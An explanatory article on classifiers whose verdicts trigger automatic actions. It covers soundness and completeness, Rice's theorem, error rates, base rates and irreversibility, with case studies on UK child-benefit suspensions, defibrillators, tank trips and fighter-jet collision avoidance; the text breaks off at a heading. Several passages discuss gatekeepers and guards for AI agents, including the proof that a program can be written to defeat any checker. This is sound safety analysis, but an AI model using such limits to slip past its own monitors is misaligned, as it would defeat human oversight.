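# Classifiers that trigger automatic actions: choosing between false positives and missed cases, and setting reliability requirements

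## Sound and complete verdicts, and why one usually has to choose

A classifier is a procedure that assigns each case to one of a few classes, such as spam or not spam, fraudulent or genuine, safe or unsafe. Often a person weighs the output with other information and decides what to do. In other systems, the output automatically triggers an action, such as deleting a social-media account, stopping a benefit payment, trimming an aircraft's nose down, or letting through a command from an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and operate other software). Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so the kind of mistake the classifier makes matters as much as the number of mistakes.

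The running example is an invented platform that checks 10,000,000 accounts a month, of which 1,000 are truly abusive. When the classifier's verdict is "abusive", the system permanently deletes the account. The platform's managers will accept at most one wrong deletion a month.

### The four outcomes

The act verdict is the output that triggers the automatic action. On the platform, it is "abusive". For a gatekeeper that screens an AI agent's programs, it is "allow", because the action is letting a program run, which cannot be undone. An action is warranted when the facts justify it, whatever the classifier's output. Each case therefore has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the classifier gives the act verdict and whether the action is warranted.

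| | Action warranted | Action not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Act verdict given** | Right action | Wrong action (the verdict is a false positive) |
| **Act verdict not given** | Miss (a false negative) | Right inaction |

A procedure is *sound* if it gives the act verdict only when the action is warranted, which leaves the top right cell of the table empty. A procedure is *complete* if it gives the act verdict whenever the action is warranted, which leaves the bottom left cell empty. If A is the set of cases that get the act verdict and W is the set of cases that warrant the action, then soundness means A ⊆ W, completeness means W ⊆ A, and a procedure with both properties has A = W and makes no mistakes.

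Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A platform that never deletes anything is perfectly sound, but all 1,000 abusive accounts stay. Deleting everything is perfectly complete, but causes 9,999,000 wrong deletions in the first month. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) similarly notes that a tester which never reports a bug is trivially sound. A claim of soundness is therefore worth little unless one also knows how much the procedure misses, and the same is true of completeness and the number of wrong actions.

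### Why the two words change places

Much of the literature on software tools uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round. Bertrand Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, explains how this happens with the example of dead code, the parts of a program that can never run. Suppose an analyzer wrongly concludes that a piece of code is dead. If the analyzer is a style checker, which warns programmers about sloppy code, Meyer classes the mistake as incompleteness, because the tool has reported a problem that is not there. If the analyzer belongs to an optimizing compiler, which translates a program into a faster form and removes dead code on the way, the same mistake is unsoundness, because the compiler deletes code that it should have kept.

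Meyer's definitions require a person to first choose which cases are desirable and which are violations. A sound analysis rejects every violation, and a complete one accepts every desirable case. Dead code is a violation for a style checker but desirable for a compiler, which can remove it to gain speed. Negating the desired property swaps soundness and completeness, which Meyer calls duality. For example, when a bank's fraud filter refuses a genuine purchase, the filter is incomplete from the viewpoint of a bank that wants to stop fraud, and unsound from the viewpoint of a customer who wants to pay.

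A reader of Meyer's blog objected that he had "sound" and "complete" backwards, since in logic a sound system proves only true things. Meyer replied that he takes the analyzer's claim to be "this program passes". Soundness then means that any program that passes has no error, or equivalently, that the analyzer rejects any program with an error. So a sound analyzer reports all errors, which is consistent with the meaning of soundness in logic.

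How Meyer's terms correspond to the ones defined above depends on which claim triggers the action. If the system acts on "passes" (run the program, make the payment), Meyer's soundness is the soundness defined above. If it acts on "fails" (delete the account, block the message), Meyer's soundness is completeness as defined above.

| System | Act verdict | Soundness rules out | Completeness rules out |
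|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | "Abusive", so delete | Deleting an innocent account | Leaving an abusive account up |
| Optimizing compiler | "Dead", so remove | Removing code that can run | Keeping code that cannot run |
| Gatekeeper for an AI agent's programs | "Safe", so run | Running a harmful program | Refusing a harmless program |

Published sources use "sound" in two different ways. The coding standard of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) defines a sound tool as one without false alarms. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, defines soundness in bug detection as the ability to find every error of a certain class. In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Yannis Smaragdakis (2016) found both meanings within program analysis. Researchers who run programs to test them generally mean "warns only of true bugs", while those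 who analyze the text of programs mean "catches all bugs". A buyer who reads "sound" on a data sheet therefore still has to ask whether the tool rules out false alarms or missed bugs.

Meyer recommends that a tool that cannot be both sound and complete should tolerate false alarms, because a missed error does more damage. He adds that false alarms make an analyzer useless in practice, because programmers stop reading its output. Both remarks concern tools that advise. A programmer can dismiss a style checker's false alarm in a minute, but on the platform a false alarm leads directly to a deletion, with no one to dismiss it first.

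### Rice's theorem

No engineer, however skilled, can build a procedure that is both sound and complete for one large family of questions, those about what computer programs do. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) established this limit. In modern terms, it applies to any property that depends only on what a program does when it runs, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can accept every program as input, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the program has the property.

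A short argument shows why, using an example from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026). A gatekeeper reads programs and must approve those that never perform one forbidden operation, "opening the safe". The act verdict is "safe", after which the system runs the program. We call the gatekeeper G and assume that it always finishes. We can then write a program D that works as follows.

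1. D obtains a copy of its own text. (A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that one can write programs that do this.)
2. D runs G on that text internally, with no outside effect. An answer arrives, because G always finishes.
3. If the answer is "safe", D opens the safe. If the answer is "unsafe", D stops and does nothing.

G is wrong about D whichever verdict it gives. If G approves D, then D opens the safe, and the approval was a wrong action. If G refuses D, then D is harmless, and the refusal was a miss. Improving G does not solve the problem, because the improved version has a new D that it gets wrong.

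The same argument works for any other property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. Let D behave like a program without the property when G answers "has it", and like a program with the property when G answers "lacks it". G is again wrong about D, and this general result is known as Rice's theorem.

Pérez-Acle wrote a program of this kind against each of four simple, sound certifiers. No certifier ever approved the program written against it, and none of the programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps, so each was a harmless program that a sound certifier had missed. Each program was less than a thousand characters longer than its certifier. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a counterpart for AI agents. For every predictor that always finishes, there is an agent that the predictor gets wrong on every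 input.

A program can be hard to judge even if it doesn't refer to the checker. Pérez-Acle's plainest example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as still an open question. A test run of a million steps took the program past 2,000,000 without opening the safe, but this doesn't show that it would stay closed for larger numbers. Any sound gatekeeper that approved the program would in effect have proved the conjecture.

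The theorem applies only to procedures that always finish. A procedure that runs a program and watches it will eventually catch every program that opens the safe, and it will never flag a harmless one. If "unsafe" is the act verdict, this procedure is sound and complete, but on many harmless programs it runs forever without an answer. It is useless to a system whose act verdict is "safe", because no amount of watching will clear every harmless program. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, an analysis may never finish, may raise false alarms or may miss errors, and tools mostly accept one or both of the last two problems because an analysis that never ends confuses its users.

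### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem rules out a general method that works for all programs, but an analyzer can still give correct answers about particular ones. Rice noted in the same paper that special methods exist for particular functions. Meyer gives the example of two loops, one that stops at once and one that plainly never stops. It is easy to write an analyzer that classifies both correctly.

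Whole classes of cases can also be decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes and gives the right answer for every case in the class. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies this to guards, the filters that block or pass a language model's output. If the model can produce any text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A finite list of banned phrases is decidable. So is the question of whether a program does harm, provided that every program stops within a number of steps that one can calculate from its text. A monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can enforce a ban on specified actions without error, even though no procedure could have sorted the same programs in advance by reading them. Amer and colleagues take this as a reason to control an agent's actions as it takes them,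 where feasible.

Time limits make it possible to check every program, but the check can still be slow. If no program may run for longer than an hour, a checker can run it for an hour and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, on some programs, take about as long as the limit. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for agents with bounded memory and running time. The question is then decidable but is among the hardest problems in a class called PSPACE, for which computer scientists expect no fast general method.

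Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested each for a fixed number of steps. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The programs were tiny and random, so the figures do not carry over to deployed software, but they fit the proof in that a program that defeats a checker is usually one written to defeat it.

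Engineers mostly keep one property and give up part of the other. The verifier for eBPF, a system for loading small extension programs into an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes practical type systems, which reject nonsensical code before it runs, as sound but not complete, and gives the example of a one-line function that applies its argument to itself. The loss can be small if the people submitting cases help. Xie and colleagues point out that a little extra information from the programmer can turn an undecidable problem into one that a tool solves in time proportional to the program's length.

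A sound program analysis covers everything a program might do, but even tools meant to be sound tend to have exceptions. *In Defense of Soundiness*, an opinion piece by program-analysis researchers in Communications of the ACM, reports that they know of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that does not make some unsound choices on purpose. For example, many tools treat JavaScript's `eval`, a command that runs a piece of text as code, as if it did nothing, because covering everything it could do would make the results too vague to use. The paper coined the term "soundy" for such tools and asked other researchers to state the exceptions openly. Anyone planning to base an irreversible action on a claim of soundness should ask for a list of those exceptions.

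### Learned classifiers and their error rates

Rice's theorem applies to programs, not to whether an account's owner is abusive. The simpler obstacle on the platform is that two different accounts can have identical records of posts, log-in times and complaints from other users, and the classifier works from those records. Suppose one such account belongs to a spam operation and the other to a shopkeeper who advertises too much. A fixed procedure gives both the same verdict. If it deletes them, it wrongly deletes the shopkeeper's account, and if it keeps them, it misses a spammer. When cases that warrant the action can have the same record as cases that do not, no fixed procedure working from that record can be both sound and complete, however much it is trained.

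A classifier fitted to labelled examples is normally neither sound nor complete, unless its operators set it never to act or always to act. Fitting the examples well does not prove that it will judge the next case correctly. Amer and colleagues conclude that a requirement that depends on meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary. They stress that their impossibility theorem sets no minimum for the average error. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many possible texts and still rarely be wrong about the ones people send.

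The rates follow directly from the four outcomes. Count the right actions (a), wrong actions (w), misses (m) and right inactions (i) over some period. Then:

- false-positive rate = w / (w + i), the share of cases *not* warranting the action that get the act verdict;
- miss rate = m / (m + a), the share of cases warranting the action that do not get it;
- precision = a / (a + w), the share of act verdicts that are correct.

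Suppose the platform's classifier deletes 800 of the 1,000 abusive accounts in a month, along with 200 innocent ones. Its miss rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. Its false-positive rate is 200/9,999,000, or about 0.002%, and its precision is 800/1,000, or 80%. The false-positive rate is very low even though one deletion in five is wrong, because innocent accounts vastly outnumber abusive ones. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the action is warranted, is only 0.01%.

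A sound procedure has a false-positive rate of zero, and a complete one has a miss rate of zero. A rate of zero over one month does not prove that a procedure is sound or complete, since a classifier that made no wrong deletion in March may make one in April. The two terms are sometimes swapped. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) calls a tool sound if it misses nothing, so it treats precision as a graded measure of completeness and recall (one minus the miss rate) as a graded measure of soundness. Meyer's article also puts numbers on soundness, but its formulas divide by different totals and do not agree, so it is safer to start from the four counts.

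### Moving the threshold

Most learned classifiers produce a score before they produce a verdict. The score might be a number from 0 to 1, higher for accounts that more closely resemble known abusive ones. The threshold is the score at which the verdict changes. The invented figures below show how the platform's counts might look at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Abusive accounts deleted | Innocent accounts deleted | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
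|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 950 | 10,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 0.002% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 0.00005% |

When the operators raise the threshold, accounts can leave the group marked for deletion but none can join it, so wrong deletions can only fall or stay the same, and misses can only rise or stay the same. A threshold above every possible score gives the trivial procedure that deletes no accounts, and a threshold of 0 gives the one that deletes them all. Precision usually rises with the threshold, but it can fall if a few innocent accounts have the highest scores.

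Even the strictest setting in the table makes five wrong deletions a month, five times what the managers will accept, and it misses half of the abusive accounts. They could raise the threshold further to make fewer wrong deletions, but they would miss more abusive accounts. To reduce both kinds of error at once, they would need better evidence or a better model, so that the score separates abusive accounts from innocent ones more cleanly.

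## Working out what each error costs when the verdict acts by itself

Raising the platform's threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 would cut wrong deletions from 200 to 5 a month but raise missed abusive accounts from 200 to 500. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### From alert to action

Replacing an alert with an automatic deletion doesn't change the false-positive rate, but each false positive now deletes someone's account instead of taking up a few minutes of a moderator's time.

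Automation also lets errors pile up before anyone notices. The platform checks about 230 accounts a minute, so a fault that goes unnoticed for an hour affects the verdicts on some 14,000 accounts. These errors may all have one cause. If an update misreads one country's time zone, ordinary evening log-ins look like a machine posting at four in the morning, and the classifier makes the same mistake on account after account. A moderator might make it too, but would probably become suspicious after the first few dozen. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

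A long-run average can hide a burst of errors. One wrong deletion a month for ten years gives the same average as 120 in one afternoon and none for the rest of the decade.

Some of the harm is also permanent. Once the platform has erased an owner's messages and photographs, giving the owner a new account does not restore them.

### Listing the harms

Anyone setting up such a system can start by asking what harm each kind of error does, who bears that harm, how fast it arrives, and whether anyone can undo it. For the platform, the answers might look like this.

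| | Wrong deletion | Missed abusive account |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | The owner loses messages, photographs, contacts and perhaps a livelihood | Spam, fraud or harassment continues |
| **Who bears it** | The owner, and people who relied on the account | Other users, and later the platform's reputation |
| **How fast it arrives** | At once | Gradually, with each post |
| **Can anyone undo it?** | No | The platform can still delete the account later, but some victims' losses are permanent |

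If the classifier misses a fraudulent account, the platform can still delete it a week later on better evidence, but it can't restore an account it deleted by mistake. This is a reason to accept more missed cases to avoid false positives, though not a conclusive one, since a fraudster can do a lot of damage in a week.

Operators can easily overlook harm to people outside the organization, because their own records show staff time and money saved but not a stranger's lost photographs. They can also easily count an action as reversible because they can reverse their own part of it. A benefits office can pay missed benefits later, but a family that has already missed its rent may not get back to where it was.

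The harms then need a common scale, but it can be rough. If a wrong deletion is between 50 and 200 times as bad as a week's delay, the right decision may well be the same across that range.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a verdict is 95% likely to be right. A wrong action would cost 100 units and nobody could undo it. Waiting would cost 1 unit, including the harm that an abusive account does in the meantime, and would settle the matter. The average costs are:

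- acting now: 0.05 × 100 = 5 units;
- waiting: 1 unit.

Waiting costs a fifth as much as acting, even though the verdict is very probably right. With these costs, acting becomes the better choice only when the verdict is more than 99% likely to be right. Now suppose that the operators could fully undo a wrong action for 2 units. Acting would then cost 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 units on average, a tenth of the cost of waiting. Making the action reversible has changed the better decision from waiting to acting, with no change in the classifier's accuracy.

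The idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when the future value of the untouched land is uncertain and development can't be reversed. An owner who waits can still build later, so if people may learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. Even a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average results should count this value.

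Waiting has this value only if it brings information that could change the decision. In the example, avoiding every mistake would prevent a loss of 5 units, so an investigation that adds more than 5 units of loss isn't worthwhile. If a week's delay exposed only a fifth of the mistakes, the total loss from waiting would be 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 units, the same as from acting at once. If the account were draining other users' savings, a week's delay might cause a loss of 50 units, so the platform should act immediately.

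The 95% in the calculation also has to be the probability that this particular verdict is right, not the share of all accounts that the classifier judges correctly, which is nearly always far higher when abuse is rare. At a threshold of 0.90, the platform's precision is 80%, so acting on a typical "act" verdict would carry an expected loss of 20 units, not 5.

### Child benefit and travel records

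In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a large exercise to stop child benefit for families who seemed to have moved abroad. The verdict that triggered action was "may have left the country", and HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC told the watchdog that staff, not software, made each suspension, so the action was not fully automatic, but payments still stopped before anyone had asked the family for an explanation.

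In a 2024 pilot, HMRC had sent details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger records and identified those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Because the records show only who intended to fly, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs of continuing UK employment, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible. It took this result as support for suspending payments immediately, although almost four in ten of the suspended claimants were entitled to the money.

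For the full exercise, HMRC used temporary staff and dropped the payroll check at the start because it judged the check too complicated for them. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. By October, it had suspended payments in 23,794 cases.

Most of those families were entitled to the benefit. As of 27 July 2026, about 14,400 claimants were eligible, 9,300 were ineligible and 100 cases remained open, according to figures that HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave Parliament's Treasury Committee. The verdict's precision was therefore about 39%. The eligible count could be too high, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of proof. It could also be too low, because HMRC's process was to end payments to claimants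 who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible.

A gap in the data made many people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, across the land border, appear never to have returned. Of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the exercise, 744 (90%) were eligible. Cancelled trips caused other errors. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

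The suspensions also outpaced the complaints. HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week until mid-September, then quickly increased the number. It realized around mid-October that something was wrong, but opened 4,599 enquiries in the week of 13 October and 5,240 the following week. Those two weeks account for about two-fifths of the total.

HMRC had considered the harm to eligible families beforehand, but described it as a small administrative burden. Its performance figures covered losses prevented and the share of ineligible claims, but included no direct measure of the effect on claimants. Families told reporters about the sudden loss of income, demands for repayment and the stress of proving where they lived. Every claimant whose flight was to a country in the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC backdated the payments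 of everyone it found eligible, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It estimated the public money saved at about £60 million.

Waiting would have cost little. Child benefit for one child is £27.05 a week in 2026–27, so paying an ineligible family for four more weeks costs about £108, which HMRC can try to recover. Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments, and it has restored the payroll check. A simplified version of that check, run on the suspended cases in autumn 2025, cleared 5,327 of them, or 22%. The verdict is still wrong about half the time, as almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed under the new process by late July 2026 were ineligible. But a family that replies in time now has to deal with a letter rather than a loss of income.

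### Defibrillators that wait longer

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat from inside the chest. When it classifies a rhythm as dangerously fast, it delivers either a burst of small, rapid pulses (pacing) or an electric shock. Missing such a rhythm can kill the patient within minutes, which seems a good reason to set the device to act quickly. The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether stricter criteria for treatment would reduce unneeded treatment and deaths.

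Moss, Schuger and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had received the device as a precaution to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. They counted treatment as inappropriate when the patient did not have a rhythm the device is meant to treat. The table compares the stricter settings with the conventional one and gives 95% confidence intervals for deaths.

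| Setting | When the device acts | First inappropriate treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute; after 1 second at 200 or more | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 79% lower | 55% lower (15% to 76% lower) |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199; 12 seconds at 200–249; 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 76% lower | 44% lower (70% lower to 2% higher) |

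There is strong evidence that stricter settings prevent inappropriate treatment. The evidence that they reduce deaths is weaker, and the trial could not rule out that the delayed setting had no survival benefit. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results hypothesis-generating. Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, which reports on the trial's presentation at an American Heart Association meeting, adds that few patients died. The investigators suggested that patients may have lived longer because fewer inappropriate shocks had damaged their hearts. A follow-up analysis, *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* (2014), said the cause had still not been fully evaluated.

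The stricter settings also reduced *appropriate* treatment, meaning treatment for rhythms the device is meant to treat, and the patients did no worse. The American College of Cardiology infers that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. Treatment was therefore not always needed even when the diagnosis was correct, and a few more seconds of observation could show whether it was. The college also suggests that pacing, which seems milder than a shock, may itself do harm. A list of harms should therefore include those an action causes when the verdict is correct.

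### When a miss is the catastrophe

In other systems, a wrong action does little harm but a miss is disastrous. A fuel storage tank often has a high-level trip, a device that stops the pump and closes the valves when the liquid reaches a set height. The verdict that triggers this action is "too full". An unnecessary trip loses the plant some production, but if the device fails to trip, fuel can spill and explode.

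Suppose a false trip costs 100 units and a missed overflow costs 1,000,000. The designers should then aim to catch every overflow, even if that means accepting up to 10,000 false trips for each one prevented. The system should not wait for more evidence, because the tank may overflow in the meantime.

The plant also can't safely rely on alerts alone. In *Functional Safety*, Vaudrey and de Salis (2017) describe the 1994 accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where 275 alarms went off in the last 10.7 minutes, leaving an operator about two seconds to read, understand and act on each one. They credit automatic safety functions with preventing a number of industrial disasters.

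The process-safety specialists Vaudrey and de Salis also warn that false trips do more harm than they appear to. Each one forces the plant to shut down and start up again, and accidents happen more often during those phases than in steady operation. If false trips become too frequent, operators may also bypass the trip by switching it off or overriding it. A fairly typical example is staff disabling explosion suppressors that keep going off for no reason. Vaudrey and de Salis are drawing on professional experience and give no figures for how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and even a small amount of bypassing would matter.

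Even occasional bypassing can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive trip. In an invented example, a sensitive trip misses 1% of dangerous events, while a less sensitive one, which has far fewer false trips and is never bypassed, misses 3%. If operators bypass the sensitive trip 10% of the time, and danger is as likely then as at any other time, it works in 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1% of dangerous events. Its real miss rate is 10.9%, more than three times that of the less sensitive trip. The sensitive trip loses its advantage once operators bypass it a little more than 2% of the time.

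The more sensitive setting is still better if operators cannot bypass the trip or rarely have a reason to. But the designers have to compare miss rates in the plant as people will run it, and count the accidents that extra restarts cause.

Reliable trips can also change how operators behave. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where there was a huge explosion in 2005, operators had got used to relying on the safety system to stop the flow when they filled a tank. Vaudrey and de Salis point out that a device meant for rare emergencies then becomes part of routine operation and has to work far more often than its designers assumed.

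### A safeguard that puts the crash last

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. The verdict that triggers it is "collision imminent". The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the mapped terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

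A miss here usually means a dead pilot and a destroyed aircraft, so one might expect the designers to have put preventing crashes first. They put it third. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's magazine, gives the requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
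2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation without interruption.
3. Prevent collisions.

A pull-up at the wrong moment can itself cause an accident, for example if the system has misjudged which way is up. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that the system switches itself off if it cannot verify the reading from its orientation sensors. The document also points to research showing that pilots turn off automatic systems that constantly interfere. A system that pilots have turned off prevents no crashes, so avoiding false alarms also helps to avoid misses. The ranking therefore does not mean that an interruption is worse than a crash.

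Engineers call an unneeded or premature intervention a nuisance. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper by the system's developers, ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. NASA's Skoog told the National Guard that avoiding nuisances is the biggest challenge in such systems.

The best time for an automatic ground collision avoidance system to act is just before a hard pull-up would no longer save the aircraft. Waiting until then does almost no harm and gives the pilot seconds in which to recover without help, but waiting any longer would lose the aircraft. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a nuisance-free intervention is "timely and aggressive".

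The system cannot wait indefinitely for the pilot, who may be unconscious. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor called three times over the radio for the student to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

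The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a controllable F-16 flies into the ground, so the designers seem to have given up little protection by ranking it last. Shapiro reports that in earlier tests the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. Those tests are good evidence that the maneuver works, but they don't show how often the system would interrupt a pilot who was in no danger. When the FAA, the US aviation regulator, sponsored an evaluation of a version for small aircraft, the evaluators examined protection and nuisance separately.

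## Setting the reliability target

Ranking the harms determines which error to avoid first, but not how rare that error must be. Designers set that limit with a reliability target, the highest error rate they will allow. They need separate targets for wrong actions and misses, because either target is easy to meet alone.

### From tolerable harm to an error rate

Designers can derive a reliability target in three steps. First, the people responsible decide how much harm they can tolerate in a given period. They then divide that amount by the number of occasions in the period on which the harm could happen (the exposure). Finally, they allocate the result among the safeguards meant to prevent the harm.

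The platform's managers will tolerate one wrong deletion a month. The system checks innocent accounts 9,999,000 times a month, and each check could lead to a wrong deletion. The highest false-positive rate the managers can allow is therefore 1/9,999,000, or about 1 in 10 million. This limit applies to the whole procedure, from the arrival of the data to the deletion, not just to the classifier.

The target for misses depends on a different harm, fraud against users. Suppose an abusive account that stays up defrauds two users a month on average, and the managers can tolerate 600 defrauded users a month while they look for better methods. They can then accept 300 missed accounts out of 1,000, a miss rate of 30%. This is three million times the allowed false-positive rate, which is reasonable here because innocent accounts vastly outnumber abusive ones and the platform can still delete a missed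 account later.

The managers also have to say whether "one a month" is an average or a ceiling. If wrong deletions happen independently and average one a month, about 26% of months will have two or more. For 95% of months to have no more than one, the average would have to be about 0.36 a month, or a false-positive rate of about 1 in 28 million. Neither figure covers a fault that affects thousands of accounts in an afternoon, so the managers may want a separate limit on wrong deletions within a short period.

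Every target needs a unit. Errors per decision suit a system that judges separate cases. Errors per demand suit a protective function that has to work only when danger arises, such as a tank's high-level trip. Errors per hour suit a function that runs continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls. The platform makes about 13,700 checks an hour, so one wrong deletion a month is about one error per 10 million decisions, or one per 730 hours. Applying aviation's best-known figure, one in a billion per hour, to the platform would mean one wrong deletion in 114,000 years.

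The exposure should include only occasions that carry the risk. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on showing that the systems of large aircraft are safe, does not allow manufacturers to average a danger that arises in only one phase of flight over the whole flight. The platform could make a similar mistake by counting dormant accounts if the classifier never flags them. If 6,000,000 of its accounts are dormant, one wrong deletion a month is still 1 in 10 million overall, but the innocent owner of an active account faces a risk of 1 in 4 million.

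### The base-rate effect

Suppose the managers now buy a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%. Each month, it gives these results:

- innocent accounts flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,000 = 9,999;
- abusive accounts flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900;
- precision: 900 / (900 + 9,999) = 8%.

The detector easily meets the target for misses. But if the platform automatically deleted everything the detector flagged, more than nine in ten deletions would be wrong, and the number of wrong deletions would be 10,000 times the platform's limit.

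The general formula uses the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false-positive rate f:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The same relation is easier to follow as odds. The odds that an act verdict is right are the odds before the check, b/(1 − b), multiplied by (1 − m)/f. On the platform, the odds that an account is abusive start at 1 to 9,999. The detector multiplies them by 0.90/0.001 = 900, which still brings them to only about 1 to 11.

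People tend to overlook how common a condition is to begin with, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson then applied the arithmetic to software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. He assumed figures he thought reasonable for a small installation: 1,000,000 log records and two attempted intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. At those volumes, 2 records in 100,000 would show an intrusion. The table shows what share of alarms would be real.

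| Intrusions detected | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | About 2% |

Missing almost a third of the intrusions only slightly lowers the share of alarms that are real, but raising the false-positive rate a hundredfold makes nearly every alarm false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, and worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. A system that automatically cut off a user's access after each alarm would also do so after every false one.

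The unit of the false-positive rate matters in this example too. Axelsson groups the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives one false alarm a day if it applies to events, but ten a day if it applies to records.

Precision depends on the base rate, so it makes a poor target on its own. Suppose the platform deters nine-tenths of its abusers, leaving 100 a month. The same detector now flags 90 abusive accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so its precision falls from 8% to below 1%, although it works as well as before. A limit on the false-positive rate, or on the number of wrong deletions, avoids this problem. The managers should still track precision alongside that limit.

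### Sharing the target among safeguards

The detector alone would cause 9,999 wrong deletions a month, so another safeguard has to stop all but one of them. Suppose a second check examines every flagged account, and the system deletes only the accounts that this check confirms as abusive. The combined false-positive rate is then the detector's rate multiplied by the second check's rate. To reach 1 in 10 million, the second check may wrongly confirm at most 1 in 10,000 of the innocent accounts that reach it, since 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

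Engineers need to measure the second check's false positive rate on innocent accounts that the detector has already flagged. Those accounts look abusive, so the second check may well misclassify them too. A check that misclassifies 1 in 10,000 ordinary accounts might misclassify 1 in 50 of these, and the platform would then make 200 wrong deletions a month instead of one. Engineers can multiply two rates measured separately on ordinary accounts only if the two checks make their mistakes independently.

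Adding a second check that must agree before the system acts reduces wrong actions but increases misses. The detector catches 90% of abusive accounts, and the platform needs to delete at least 70%, so the second check must confirm at least 0.70/0.90 = 78% of the abusive accounts that reach it. It must also confirm no more than 1 in 10,000 of the innocent accounts that reach it.

### One in a billion per flight hour

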